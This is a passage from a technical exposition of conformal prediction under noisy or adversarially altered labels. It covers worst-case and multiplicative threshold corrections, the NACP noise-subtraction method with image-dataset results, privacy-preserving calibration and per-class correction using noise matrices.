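No score protects coverage against every kind of noise. Almost any noise also lowers coverage for some choice of score. Einbinder and colleagues prove that if the recorded labels have different overall frequencies from the true ones, there is a score for which calibrating on the recorded labels gives lower coverage of the true labels than calibrating on the true labels would.

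The proof uses a score that is 0 for every label in a set A and 1 for every other label, where A contains the labels that are more common among the recorded labels than among the true ones. The threshold can only be 0, which makes every prediction set equal to A, or 1, which admits all labels. It is 0 when at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ of the calibration labels belong to A. Recorded labels belong to A more often than true labels do, so calibrating on noisy labels produces the smaller set more often than calibrating on true labels.

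In the filter, A contains only "safe". With 100 calibration examples and a 95% target, the threshold is 0 if at least 96 of the labels are "safe". This happens 63% of the time with the reviewers' labels and about 2% of the time with the true labels. Average clean coverage is 93.7% after noisy calibration and 99.8% after clean calibration.

The theorem compares calibration on noisy labels with calibration on clean labels. Clean calibration may give more coverage than the target, so noisy labels push coverage below the target only if they reduce it by more than that surplus.

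Choosing A separately for each input extends the construction to noise that preserves the overall label frequencies but changes the label probabilities at individual inputs. Noise is harmless under every score only if it leaves all label probabilities unchanged at essentially every input. One example is replacing each label with an independent draw from the clean label distribution at its input, which makes F and F̃ identical.

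Fitting a model to noisy labels pushes its scores in this direction even when nobody intends it, by lowering the scores of the labels that the errors tend to produce.

### Correcting for the worst case

Protection against every pattern of errors is possible if the user can limit how far apart the two score distributions are. Let d be a number such that F̃(t) − F(t) ≤ d for every t. Calibrating at 1 − α + d instead of 1 − α then restores the guarantee, since

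clean coverage ≥ noisy coverage − d ≥ (1 − α + d) − d = 1 − α.

The share of wrong labels is always a valid choice of d, because only wrongly labeled examples contribute to the gap. With a 90% target and at most 4% wrong labels, the user calibrates at 94%.

No smaller correction works in general without more information about the errors. In the filter, a target of 90.5% requires calibration at 96.5%, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Calibrating at 95.5% would leave the threshold at 0.2 and clean coverage at 90%, below the target.

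This protection becomes useless once d reaches α, because every set then contains all K labels. At a 95% target, only 5% of the labels need to be wrong for this to happen. If the errors turn out to be harmless, the correction also raises coverage needlessly above the target, to as much as 1 − α + 2d + 1/(n + 1) when no scores tie.

Clarkson and colleagues obtain a bound of this kind for calibration data in which a fraction ε of the examples come from a different distribution. If F₂ is the distribution function of those examples' scores, then F̃ = (1 − ε)F + εF₂, and the gap at any t is ε times the difference between F₂ and F. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α minus ε times the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between F and F₂, which is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. They point out that contaminating examples with high scores only make the sets larger, whereas those with low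 scores can push coverage below the target.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound, using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If each calibration pair is within total variation distance ε of the test pair and all pairs are independent, then

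coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2εn/(n + 1).

The factor of two arises because the proof swaps the test example with a calibration example, which changes the distribution at two positions. But the theorem also holds when each example has its own distribution, and a version of it holds when examples are dependent. For label noise with independent examples from one distribution, the direct argument gives a stronger guarantee. In the filter, where the total variation distance is 6%, it guarantees 89% coverage at a 95% target, while the general bound guarantees about 83%. The filter's actual coverage is 90%.

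### Raise the coverage level, not the error level

Einbinder and colleagues derive a correction from Barber and colleagues' bound, but their formula appears to have the wrong sign. They recommend running conformal prediction at error level α′ = α + 2εn/(n + 1). A higher error level lowers the threshold, which makes any undercoverage worse.

The right direction follows from the bound. At error level α′, clean coverage is at least 1 − α′ − 2εn/(n + 1). For this to equal 1 − α, the user needs

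α′ = α − 2εn/(n + 1).

With α = 0.10, ε = 0.02 and a large calibration set, the corrected formula gives α′ = 0.06 and calibration at 94%. The printed formula gives α′ = 0.14 and calibration at 86%, which would miss a 90% target even with perfect labels and no ties. In the 2022 preprint, Einbinder and colleagues also add the noise term instead of subtracting it, but without the factor of two.

The bound needs ε to be the distance between the distributions of the pairs (X, Y) and (X, Ỹ), although their notation suggests the distance between the overall distributions of Y and Ỹ. Label errors can cancel out in the class frequencies, as they did in the faulty upper bound from the previous section, so the distance between the overall distributions can miss them.

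### A better correction when no class has too many errors

Subtracting d from α treats every wrong label as if it fell on an example where it could do the most damage. A user who knows that annotators get every kind of case right reasonably often can do much better. Let r be a lower limit on the probability that the recorded label is correct, whatever the true class and the input. A prediction set that omits a true label also omits the recorded label whenever the two agree, so

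P(Ỹ ∉ C(X)) ≥ P(Y ∉ C(X) and Ỹ = Y) ≥ r · P(Y ∉ C(X)).

Calibrating on noisy labels at error level α′ keeps the error rate on noisy labels at or below α′, so the clean error rate is at most α′/r. Setting α′ = rα restores the target coverage. This is the label-noise case of a theorem by Barber and colleagues for data in which a fraction 1 − r comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest is clean.

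For random replacement with ten classes and ε = 0.05, the chance of a correct label is r = 0.955. Multiplying the 10% miscoverage rate by r gives 9.55%, so the user calibrates at 90.45% instead of 90%. The guarantee then holds for any model and any score, even if the ranking condition from the previous section, under which no correction is needed, fails. Subtracting the share of wrong labels from the miscoverage rate instead would raise the calibration level to 94.5%.

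In the filter, 6% of all labels are wrong, but reviewers label only 40% of unsafe messages correctly, so r = 0.4. For a 95% target, the user sets α′ = 0.02 and calibrates at 98%. This raises the threshold to 0.8, so clear messages get {safe} and ambiguous ones get {safe, unsafe}. The additive correction fails here because d = 0.06 is larger than α = 0.05, so every message would get both labels. Using the overall accuracy of 94% in place of r would be a mistake, because the user would then calibrate at 95.3%, which leaves the threshold at 0.2.

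Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) show in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* that this multiplicative correction cannot be relaxed in general. They assume that a fraction δ of the calibration data comes from an arbitrary distribution. For every error level above α(1 − δ), they construct a case in which clean coverage falls below 1 − α once the calibration set is large enough. Coverage falls most when the contaminated points have scores of zero. These points never count as misses, so the clean error rate is the noisy error rate divided by 1 − δ.

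The two corrections differ so much because they assume different things about the label errors. If the user knows only that 5% of labels are wrong, coverage at a 90% target could be as low as 85%, because the errors might all fall on a rare class that the model ranks low. If every true label has at least a 95% chance of being recorded correctly, coverage is at least 89.5%.

### Labels altered on purpose

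An attacker can choose which labels to change after seeing the whole calibration set, so the errors need not follow any probability model. But changing m labels moves the threshold by at most m ranks, which limits the loss of coverage.

Let S₍ₖ₎ be the k-th smallest clean score and S̃₍ₖ₎ the k-th smallest after the attack. At least k of the scores after the attack are no larger than S̃₍ₖ₎. At most m of those belong to examples the attacker changed, so at least k − m clean scores are also no larger than S̃₍ₖ₎. Therefore S̃₍ₖ₎ ≥ S₍ₖ₋ₘ₎. The same argument with the clean and attacked scores swapped gives S̃₍ₖ₎ ≤ S₍ₖ₊ₘ₎.

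With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If an attacker changes 20 labels, coverage may drop to 881/1001, or about 88%. A user can guard against up to 20 altered labels by taking the 921st smallest score instead. That score is at least as large as the clean 901st, so coverage is at least 90% whatever the attacker knows, including the model and the test example.

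The multiplicative correction does not give this protection. Treating 20 labels in 1,000 as 2% contamination gives an error level of 0.098 and a rank of 903. The attacker can push the threshold down to the clean 883rd score, which gives coverage of about 88%. The multiplicative bound holds only if every kind of case has a good chance of a correct label, but this attacker can target the examples with the highest scores.

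An attacker can lower the threshold simply by finding examples whose true label has a high score and giving them the label that the model ranks first. An annotator who accepts the model's suggestion whenever a case is hard has much the same effect unintentionally.

An attacker may also plant high scores to make the sets too large to be useful. For numerical predictions, Zhang and colleagues show that contamination can widen the intervals without limit once its share reaches α, but only by a bounded amount below that. The rank correction makes this attack easier. In the example with 1,000 scores, an attacker needs 100 altered labels to put the uncorrected threshold above every remaining clean score. If the user guards against 50 altered labels by taking the 951st smallest score as the threshold, the attacker needs only 50.

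As long as the calibration labels are correct, poisoned training data can make the sets less informative but can't push coverage below the target. If an attacker can alter both the training and calibration data, a single training example may change the score of every calibration example, so counting ranks no longer helps.

Several recent defences therefore divide the data into separate parts. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a method by Scholten and Günnemann (2025) that combines predictions from models trained on different parts of the data and is provably robust to poisoned training data and altered test inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe EnCP (Yang and colleagues, 2026) as a partition-and-vote defence against a bounded number of poisoned training or calibration examples. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with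 Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes earlier work that instead bounds how much an attack can change the scores and builds the prediction sets from those bounds.

Partitioning the data limits the effect of altered examples, as a simple voting scheme shows. Suppose we split the data into B separate parts, then train a model and calibrate prediction sets on each part. Each part's prediction set counts as one vote for every label it contains, and a label enters the final set if it gets more than B/2 votes. An altered example belongs to only one part, so m altered examples change at most m votes on any label. Lowering the threshold from B/2 to B/2 − m votes therefore keeps every label that the final set would have included had the data not been altered.

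The vote weakens the coverage guarantee. If each set misses the true label with probability at most α, the expected share of sets that miss it is also at most α. By Markov's inequality, the chance that at least half miss it is at most 2α. Each part must therefore calibrate at α/2 to guarantee the original target, using only its own share of the data. With 1,000 calibration examples in 50 parts and a 90% target, each part has 20 examples, and its threshold is the ⌈21 × 0.95⌉ = 20th smallest score, which is its largest. With 60 parts of 16 or 17 examples, the rank would exceed the number of scores, and every set would contain all the labels.

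## How large do the sets become, and how can uniform noise be subtracted?

The corrections for worst-case errors all raise the threshold. When the errors are random replacements, the threshold is usually too high already, so the sets contain more labels than necessary. A user who knows the noise rate can calculate the excess and remove it.

Fix a threshold q and let m(q) be the average number of labels in a prediction set. With probability 1 − ε, no replacement takes place, and the set contains the recorded label with probability F(q), the clean coverage. With probability ε, the recorded label is a random draw from all K classes, and a set of m labels contains it with probability m/K. Adding the two cases gives the noisy coverage:

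F̃(q) = (1 − ε) F(q) + ε m(q)/K.

This identity holds for any model and any score. Calibration on noisy labels keeps the left side at about 1 − α, so

clean coverage − (1 − α) = ε/(1 − ε) × (1 − α − m/K).

Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, derive the same gap for data that arrive one example at a time. Its sign depends only on the size of the sets. With 100 classes and a 90% target, clean coverage falls below the target only if the sets average more than 90 labels. The model would then do worse than a rule that picks sets of the same size at random. The earlier guarantee for dispersive noise assumed that the model ranks the labels correctly, but for uniform noise, checking the average set size is enough, and this requires no labelled examples.

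### The cost of ignoring the noise

Clean coverage cannot exceed 100%, which limits how small the sets can be. Putting F ≤ 1 and F̃ ≥ 1 − α into the identity gives

m ≥ K(1 − α/ε).

With K = 100, ε = 0.2 and a 90% target, the average set must hold at least 50 labels. This applies even to a perfect classifier, which would need only one label per set if the calibration labels were correct. A set that always contains the true label covers the 80% of recorded labels that escaped replacement. To reach 90%, the sets must also contain half of the random draws, and for that they need half of all the classes on average. (With a finite calibration set, the bound applies to the average over calibration sets.)

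The bound is zero when ε is at most α and rises steeply above that. With 1,000 classes and a 90% target, the minimum average set size is zero labels at ε = 0.10, 167 at ε = 0.12 and 500 at ε = 0.20. A higher target also raises the bound. With a 95% target, 100 classes and ε = 0.20, the sets must average at least 75 labels.

A better model therefore does not help. In the doctoral thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) tested four neural networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes with ε = 0.2 and a 90% target. With correct calibration labels and the HPS score, the average set held between 1.5 and 3.6 labels, depending on the network. With noisy labels, it held between 501 and 504 for all four.

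Clarkson and colleagues observed the same effect on simulated data with five classes, where the minimum at ε = 0.2 is 2.5 labels. Their uncorrected sets averaged between 2.7 and 3.5 labels and contained the true label 95% to 99% of the time.

### Subtracting the random labels

The identity also shows how to repair the threshold. Solving it for clean coverage gives

F(q) = (F̃(q) − ε m(q)/K)/(1 − ε),

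and a user who knows ε can estimate everything on the right from noisy data. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, turn this into an algorithm called Noise-Aware Conformal Prediction, or NACP. It works as follows.

1. Pick a candidate threshold q. Let A(q) be the share of noisy calibration scores at or below q, which estimates noisy coverage.
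2. Build the prediction set for every calibration input at that threshold. Let B(q) be the average set size divided by K.
3. Estimate clean coverage as F̂(q) = (A(q) − εB(q))/(1 − ε).
4. Repeat over a grid of candidates and choose the threshold at which F̂(q) equals the target. If several qualify, take the largest.

The table shows how this works with 100 classes and ε = 0.2. The values are illustrative.

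| Noisy scores at or below the threshold | Average set size | Estimated clean coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | 2 | 87.0% |
| 72.6% | 3 | 90.0% |
| 76.8% | 8 | 94.0% |
| 81.6% | 16 | 98.0% |
| 90.0% | 52 | 99.5% |

Standard calibration for a 90% target would choose the threshold in the last row, where the sets average 52 labels. The right threshold is the 72.6% quantile of the noisy scores, where the sets average three labels. At that threshold, the sets contain 72.6% of the recorded labels. Unreplaced labels account for 72 percentage points (0.8 × 90%), and random replacements that fall inside the sets by chance account for the other 0.6 (0.2 × 3/100).

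The search needs to cover only part of the range. At the solution, A = (1 − α)(1 − ε) + εB. Since B is at most 1, A is at most 1 − α + αε. Every set that contains the noisy label has at least one label, so B is at least A/K, which gives A ≥ (1 − α)(1 − ε)/(1 − ε/K). In the example, the threshold must lie between the 72.1% and 92% quantiles.

Searching a grid is safer than repeatedly halving the interval because F̂ can fall as q rises, even though true clean coverage cannot. F̂ is a difference between two estimates, and a small increase in q may add several wrong labels to the prediction sets without adding any recorded label, which lowers F̂.

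NACP does not require assumptions about the model's ranking or knowledge of how common each class is. Step 2 uses only inputs, so a user with extra unlabelled inputs can add them to estimate the average set size more precisely. Noise that affects some classes more than others requires a noise matrix instead of the single number ε.

### How far off the estimate can be

Penso and colleagues bound the error in F̂ because the rank argument behind standard conformal prediction does not apply to this threshold. They use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which compares the share of n independent scores at or below each value with the true probability. The probability that the two differ by more than t at one or more values is at most 2 exp(−2nt²).

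Applied to both A and B, the inequality keeps both errors within t with probability at least 1 − 4 exp(−2nt²). Errors of that size shift F̂ by at most t(1 + ε)/(1 − ε). Setting the failure probability to δ gives the margin

Δ = √(log(4/δ)/(2nh²)), where h = (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

If the user chooses q so that F̂(q) = 1 − α + Δ, clean coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 2Δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof has a small gap because B averages K scores for each input, whereas the inequality covers one score per input. Estimating B from one randomly drawn label per input would make the argument exact.

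For ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, Δ is about 2.2 percentage points at n = 10,000 and 7.0 at n = 1,000. A user with 1,000 examples who wants 90% coverage must therefore solve for 97%. With fewer than about 490 examples, Δ exceeds ten points, so the target would exceed 100% and the sets must contain every label.

The probability 1 − δ is over the draw of the calibration set, so here at most 5% of calibration sets give coverage below the target. The usual conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

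The margin Δ is conservative. At a 90% target with small sets, it is about four times the standard deviation of F̂, which is roughly 0.6 percentage points at n = 10,000 and 1.8 at n = 1,000. Penso also found the bound too conservative in practice.

Clarkson and colleagues and Sesia and colleagues had already proposed corrected thresholds with margins of their own. Clarkson and colleagues' method, CRCP, estimates how each label scores within each recorded class, using only about n/K examples per class. Under uniform noise with equally common classes, their margin is approximately

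(2ε/(1 − ε)) √(πK/n).

For ImageNet with 25,000 calibration examples and ε = 0.2, this is 17.7 points. Sesia and colleagues' margin is 46.6 points by Penso's calculation, while NACP's is 1.9 points, even with δ = 0.001. Sesia and colleagues show that one bound on their method's excess coverage grows only as √(log K), but the number of examples in the rarest class also matters, and it shrinks as the same data are spread over more classes.

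The two earlier guarantees average over calibration sets, so their margins are not directly comparable with NACP's. However, the same inequality also gives NACP an average guarantee, with a margin of √(π/(2n))/h, which is 1.2 points in the ImageNet example and does not depend on K either. Averaging therefore does not explain why the earlier margins are large. NACP's margin is smaller because under uniform noise it has to estimate only two functions, A and B, however many classes there are.

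### What the image experiments found

Penso compared these methods on four collections of photographs, using a ResNet-18 network, a 90% target and simulated uniform noise with ε = 0.2. The table gives the average set size over 1,000 random splits using the HPS score, with coverage of the true labels in brackets. The last column includes the margin for δ = 0.001.

| Dataset | Classes | Correct labels | Noisy labels, no correction | NACP without margin | NACP with margin |
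|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.9 (90.0%) | 5.1 (99.8%) | 0.9 (90.0%) | 1.1 (95.9%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.0 (90.0%) | 50.1 (99.9%) | 2.0 (89.9%) | 2.5 (93.0%) |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 3.8 (90.0%) | 98.3 (99.8%) | 3.5 (89.3%) | 7.0 (93.6%) |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 3.6 (90.0%) | 501.3 (100.0%) | 3.6 (90.0%) | 4.8 (91.9%) |

The uncorrected sets hold about half of all the classes, as the lower bound predicts. Subtracting the noise shrinks them to nearly the size they would have with correct labels. Without the margin, coverage on TinyImageNet fell slightly short of the target. It also fell short with the two other scores that Penso tried, at 89.3% or 89.4%.

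CRCP did as well as NACP on CIFAR-10, and slightly better with the APS score. On CIFAR-100, its HPS sets averaged 11.1 labels, compared with 2.5 for NACP. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, its margin exceeded ten points, and every set contained every class. Sesia and colleagues' basic method returned every class on CIFAR-100 as well. Another version of their method uses the uncorrected threshold when that is lower, and it gave sets of about 500 labels on ImageNet.

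Penso reports that NACP gave results close to those of calibration on correct labels with only 2,500 ImageNet images, or 2.5 per class. The margin at that size is 6.1 points, so a user who wants the formal guarantee still benefits from more data.

All of these tests used noise that matched the algorithm's assumption. Penso also tried CIFAR-10N, in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers gave each CIFAR-10 photograph three labels. In one of the three sets of labels, about 18.1% were wrong. A random replacement matches the true label one time in ten, so this error rate corresponds to ε = 0.201. If the errors had been uniform, the uncorrected prediction sets would have averaged at least 5.0 labels. With the HPS score they averaged only 1.8, so the workers' mistakes must fall largely on labels that the model also ranks high.

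Applying NACP anyway reduced these sets to 1.5 labels and coverage from 93.2% to 90.4%. Penso concludes that treating human errors as uniform can still work well. The result was worse for labels that combined the three workers' answers by majority vote, about 9% of which were wrong. NACP lowered coverage on these from 91.7% to 88.5% with a randomised APS score. When errors are not uniform, NACP's guarantee does not apply, and subtracting uniform noise can push coverage below the target.

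### Correcting each score instead

An earlier method adjusts the scores one by one. Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, replace each noisy score by an estimate of what the true label's score would be:

ŝ(x, ỹ) = (1 − ε) s(x, ỹ) + ε × (average of s(x, y) over all K labels).

This treats all classes as equally likely before the recorded label is known and ignores information in the input about the true label. The threshold is the usual quantile of the adjusted scores. At test time, the preferred version compares this threshold with the original scores, because the score of every candidate label is then available.

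This worked reasonably well on four medical image collections with 7 to 11 classes. For microscope images of kidney cells, with ε = 0.2, a 90% coverage target and the APS score, the sets averaged 3.9 labels, compared with 5.1 without correction and 3.5 with correct calibration labels. Coverage with the correction was 92.6%.

With many classes, the method leaves much of the excess in place. On ImageNet, Penso measured an average of 55.9 labels with the HPS score, against 4.8 for NACP, and 276 against 21 with APS. The formula for HPS suggests why. The K predicted probabilities sum to 1, so the average score is always 1 − 1/K. If the uncorrected threshold is q, the new one is (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − 1/K), and the set contains every label with a predicted probability of at least

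(1 − ε)(1 − q) + ε/K.

When the noise pushes q close to 1, the first term almost vanishes and the cut-off is about ε/K, regardless of the target coverage. For ImageNet this is 0.0002, low enough to admit dozens of implausible labels.

The method also has no coverage guarantee, because it calibrates with one score and predicts with another. Suppose a two-class model always gives its top label 99% probability but is right only 60% of the time. With ε = 0.2 and a 90% target, the uncorrected threshold is 0.99, so every set correctly includes both labels. The adjusted threshold is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892, so every set contains only the top label and coverage is 60%.

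Penso and Goldberger's alternative version uses the adjusted score at test time too. The rank argument then guarantees coverage of the noisy label, and of the true label if the model ranks the labels correctly. But with HPS, the adjustment changes every score and the threshold in the same way, so the sets are identical to those from uncorrected calibration.

NACP avoids these problems by correcting the overall distribution of scores. It cannot identify which recorded labels are wrong, but this does not matter because coverage depends only on how many true labels score below the threshold.

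### Private labels, where the noise is deliberate

The user has to estimate ε when the labels come from human annotators, but people who randomise their own labels to protect their privacy choose ε themselves. For example, a patient might be willing to help calibrate a diagnostic model but not to tell its operator the diagnosis. Penso, Goldberger and colleagues (2025) apply NACP to this situation in *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy*.

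Local differential privacy means that each person adds randomness before sending anything, so that no one else needs to see the true data. Write η for the privacy parameter. The rule is that no report may be more than e^η times as likely under one true label as under another, so a smaller η gives more privacy. In randomised response, a standard way to satisfy the rule, a person reports the true label with probability e^η/(K − 1 + e^η) and each of the other labels with probability 1/(K − 1 + e^η). This is uniform noise with

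ε = K/(K − 1 + e^η).

The operator knows η and K, so it knows ε exactly and can run NACP on the reports. Processing the reports further does not weaken the privacy protection.

The margin Δ does not depend on the number of classes when ε is fixed, but it does when the level of privacy is fixed, because hiding the true label among more alternatives takes more noise. The table shows this effect at η = 4 with a 90% target, and its margins are for 10,000 reports and δ = 0.05.

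| Classes | Noise rate ε | Minimum average set size without correction | Margin Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.7% | 3.6 | 2.0 points |
| 100 | 65.1% | 85 | 7.0 points |
| 1,000 | 94.9% | 895 | 57 points |

This level of privacy is fairly weak, since a report may be 55 times as likely under one label as under another. With ten classes, 86% of the reports are true. At η = 1, only 23% are true and the margin is about 19 points, too large for a 90% target.

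Penso and colleagues also propose a method that keeps the input private. The operator sends each person the model, and the person computes the score of the true label. The operator then asks whether this score is below a threshold, and the person answers truthfully with probability e^η/(1 + e^η), or 98.2% at η = 4. If 88.6% answer yes, the operator can infer that about 90% of the scores lie below the threshold. It then raises or lowers the threshold and asks a new group, so that each person answers only once.

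The number of classes does not affect the accuracy of this second method, but it needs more people because it divides them into groups. By the paper's estimate, it becomes more accurate than the first method at about 100,000 examples, or when there are many classes. It also requires the operator to share the model.

Both methods were tested on five medical image collections, with η = 4 and a 90% target. Without a margin, randomised labels gave coverage between 89.4% and 92.2%, with sets about as large as those from correct labels. On a collection of abdominal scans with 11 classes, coverage with the HPS score was 89.5% for randomised labels and 84.8% for randomised answers about scores. Adding the margins raised coverage to 95.4% for randomised labels, where the average set grew from 1.9 to 2.8 labels, and to 97.8% for randomised answers, where it grew from 1.6 to 3.9.

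They suggest strengthening the protection by passing the reports through a trusted shuffler, which removes the senders' names and mixes up the order. They put the effective privacy parameter at about η/√n, which would be 0.04 for η = 4 and 10,000 people. This estimate is questionable for the first method, where each randomised label is sent with its input. Shuffling hides little in that case, because anyone who can recognise a patient's scan can still find the label attached to it.

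If the people who supply the labels trust the operator, they do not need to randomise anything themselves. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (2026) takes this approach, starting from the original data and applying the privacy requirement to the whole procedure, including model training. The labels are then correct, and the algorithm adds the noise that protects them.

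## How is the threshold corrected when some classes are mislabelled more than others?

Correcting the threshold for uniform noise requires only one number, the replacement rate ε. When annotators mislabel some classes more than others, the correction requires the whole noise matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that they record true class i as class j. It must also be able to enlarge the prediction sets as well as shrink them. Uniform noise usually makes the sets too large, but class-dependent noise can push coverage below the target, as happened when Einbinder and colleagues moved labels from rare classes to common ones.

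Sesia and colleagues correct a separate threshold for each class. Clarkson and colleagues correct a single threshold for all classes, as do Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage*. All three methods assume that the chance of each error depends only on the true class, that the user knows the noise matrix, and that this matrix has an inverse. It has no inverse if, for example, reviewers label every message "safe". The rows for "safe" and "unsafe" are then the same, and no calculation can recover which messages were unsafe.

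### Unmixing the classes

Fix a threshold q and let Hᵢⱼ(q) be the share of all inputs that truly belong to class j and whose prediction set contains label i:

Hᵢⱼ(q) = P(s(X, i) ≤ q and Y = j).

The set covers the true label when i = j, so clean coverage is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Mathematicians call this sum the trace, written Tr. The user cannot estimate H without clean labels, but can estimate its noisy counterpart,

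H̃ᵢⱼ(q) = P(s(X, i) ≤ q and Ỹ = j),

by counting calibration examples.

The inputs recorded as class j are a mixture from several true classes. Annotators record a share Tₗⱼ of the inputs in class l as class j. By assumption this share is the same whether or not the prediction set contains label i, so

H̃ᵢⱼ = Σₗ Hᵢₗ Tₗⱼ, or in matrix form H̃ = HT.

Multiplying by the inverse undoes the mixing and gives H = H̃T⁻¹. Therefore

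clean coverage = Tr(H̃(q) T⁻¹).

For uniform noise, this reduces to the formula from the previous section. The inverse then has −ε/(K(1 − ε)) in every cell, plus an extra 1/(1 − ε) on the diagonal. The entries of H̃ add up to the average set size m(q), so the trace is (F̃(q) − ε m(q)/K)/(1 − ε).

The message filter shows how the formula detects undercoverage. Its reviewers record 60% of unsafe messages as safe and make no other mistakes. With the classes in the order safe, unsafe, the rows of T are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4), and the rows of T⁻¹ are (1, 0) and (−1.5, 2.5). Each message that reviewers flag as unsafe therefore counts as 2.5 unsafe messages, and the formula subtracts the other 1.5, which they recorded as safe, from the count of safe messages.

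| | H̃, row "safe" | H̃, row "unsafe" | H̃T⁻¹, row "safe" | H̃T⁻¹, row "unsafe" | Clean coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.2 | 0.96, 0.04 | 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0, 0 | 0.90 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 0.96, 0.04 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 | 1.00 |

With a 95% target, plain calibration sets the threshold at 0.2 because the prediction sets at that threshold contain 96% of the recorded labels. But the trace formula shows that they contain only 90% of the true labels. The user therefore raises the threshold to 0.8, where ambiguous messages get both labels.

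With real data, the user can only estimate H̃. If u is the share of calibration messages that reviewers flag as unsafe, the estimated coverage at a threshold of 0.2 is 1 − 2.5u. With 100 messages, reviewers flag two or fewer about 23% of the time. The estimate is then at least 95%, and the user wrongly chooses 0.2. All three methods therefore add a safety margin, and they differ mainly in how large it has to be.

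### A corrected threshold for each class

For label-conditional coverage, the same unmixing works one label at a time. Recall that Gₖₗ(t) is the probability that label k scores at or below t on inputs from true class l, and G̃ₖₗ(t) is the same for inputs recorded as class l. Mₖₗ is the share of the inputs recorded as k that truly belong to l. Then G̃ₖₗ = Σⱼ Mₗⱼ Gₖⱼ, and with V = M⁻¹, coverage of true class k at threshold t is

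Fₖ(t) = Σₗ Vₖₗ G̃ₖₗ(t).

The weights in each row of V add up to 1, but some are usually negative. In the screening programme where readers miss 20% of abnormal scans and raise a false alarm on 1% of normal ones, the weights for the label "abnormal" are 1.241 on scans recorded as abnormal and −0.241 on scans recorded as normal. Suppose a threshold admits "abnormal" on 78.7% of the first group and 10.9% of the second. Its coverage of truly abnormal scans is

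1.241 × 78.7% − 0.241 × 10.9% = 95%.

The threshold is therefore already high enough for a 90% target, although plain calibration would raise it.

According to Penso, an advantage of working with T is that the user does not need to know the class frequencies, which M depends on. This advantage is small in practice, because the user can calculate the true frequencies from T and the recorded ones. In the filter, 96% of messages are recorded as safe and 4% as unsafe, so the true share of safe messages is 0.96 − 1.5 × 0.04 = 90%.

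Sesia and colleagues turn this into their Algorithm 1, which has five steps for each class k.

1. Compute the score of label k on every calibration input, whatever its recorded label.
2. For each recorded class l, find the share of inputs on which label k scores at or below t. This share, Ĝₖₗ(t), estimates G̃ₖₗ(t).
3. Estimate the coverage inflation factor as Δ̂ₖ(t) = Σₗ≠ₖ Vₖₗ (Ĝₖₗ(t) − Ĝₖₖ(t)).
4. Sort the nₖ scores of label k on the inputs recorded as k. Choose the smallest one, say the i-th, for which i/nₖ + Δ̂ₖ ≥ 1 − α + δₖ, where δₖ is the safety margin.
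5. If no score qualifies, set the threshold to its maximum, so that every set contains label k.

The left side in step 4 is the estimated coverage of class k, so the algorithm looks for the lowest threshold whose estimated coverage exceeds the target by the margin. The margin is

δₖ = c(nₖ) + (2 Σₗ≠ₖ |Vₖₗ| / √n*) × min{K√(π/2), 1/√n* + √(log(2Kn*)/2)}.

Here n* is the number of examples in the smallest recorded class. The first term, c(nₖ), is the average, over random samples of nₖ scores, of the largest amount by which the share of scores below any cutoff exceeds the true probability. It is about 0.63/√nₖ. The second term covers the errors in Δ̂ₖ, and its factor of 2 is there because each difference in step 3 contains two estimates.

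### What the guarantee requires

The resulting sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α for every class k (Sesia and colleagues, Theorem 2). This holds because estimated coverage at the chosen threshold is at least 1 − α + δₖ, and true coverage is below the estimate by at most the largest estimation error over all thresholds. Averaged over calibration sets, that error is at most δₖ, so true coverage is at least 1 − α.

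The theorem holds even if the model is inaccurate or ranks the labels incorrectly. Plain calibration on noisy labels has no such guarantee unless the scores satisfy a condition.

The theorem requires that errors within a class do not depend on the input, and knowing the correct noise matrix does not remove this requirement. For example, the reviewers described earlier flag every blatant unsafe message but only one in 20 subtle ones. Everything they flag is truly unsafe, so the weights for the label "unsafe" are 0 and 1, and the algorithm estimates an inflation factor of zero. With a 90% target and 1,000 flagged messages, the margin is two percentage points. Since 95% of the flagged messages are blatant, the threshold typically stays at 0, and the sets include "unsafe" for only half of the unsafe messages.

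Theorem 3 limits how far coverage can exceed the target. It assumes that:

- the scores have smooth distributions,
- label k tends to score lower on inputs recorded as k than on others,
- the inflation factor is never too negative.

Coverage of class k is then at most 1 − α + 2δₖ plus smaller terms, so it approaches the target as the smallest class grows, though this can take a lot of data. With 10,000 scans in the screening example, readers record about 495 as abnormal, and δₖ for that class is 7.1 points. Adding twice that to a 90% target gives more than 100%, so the upper bound is uninformative.

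Because the margin can outweigh the correction, Sesia and colleagues also propose an "optimistic" variant that uses whichever threshold is lower, the corrected one or the standard one. They prove that it keeps the guarantee if

Fₖ(t) − F̃ₖ(t) ≥ δₖ − (1 − α)/nₖ for every t.

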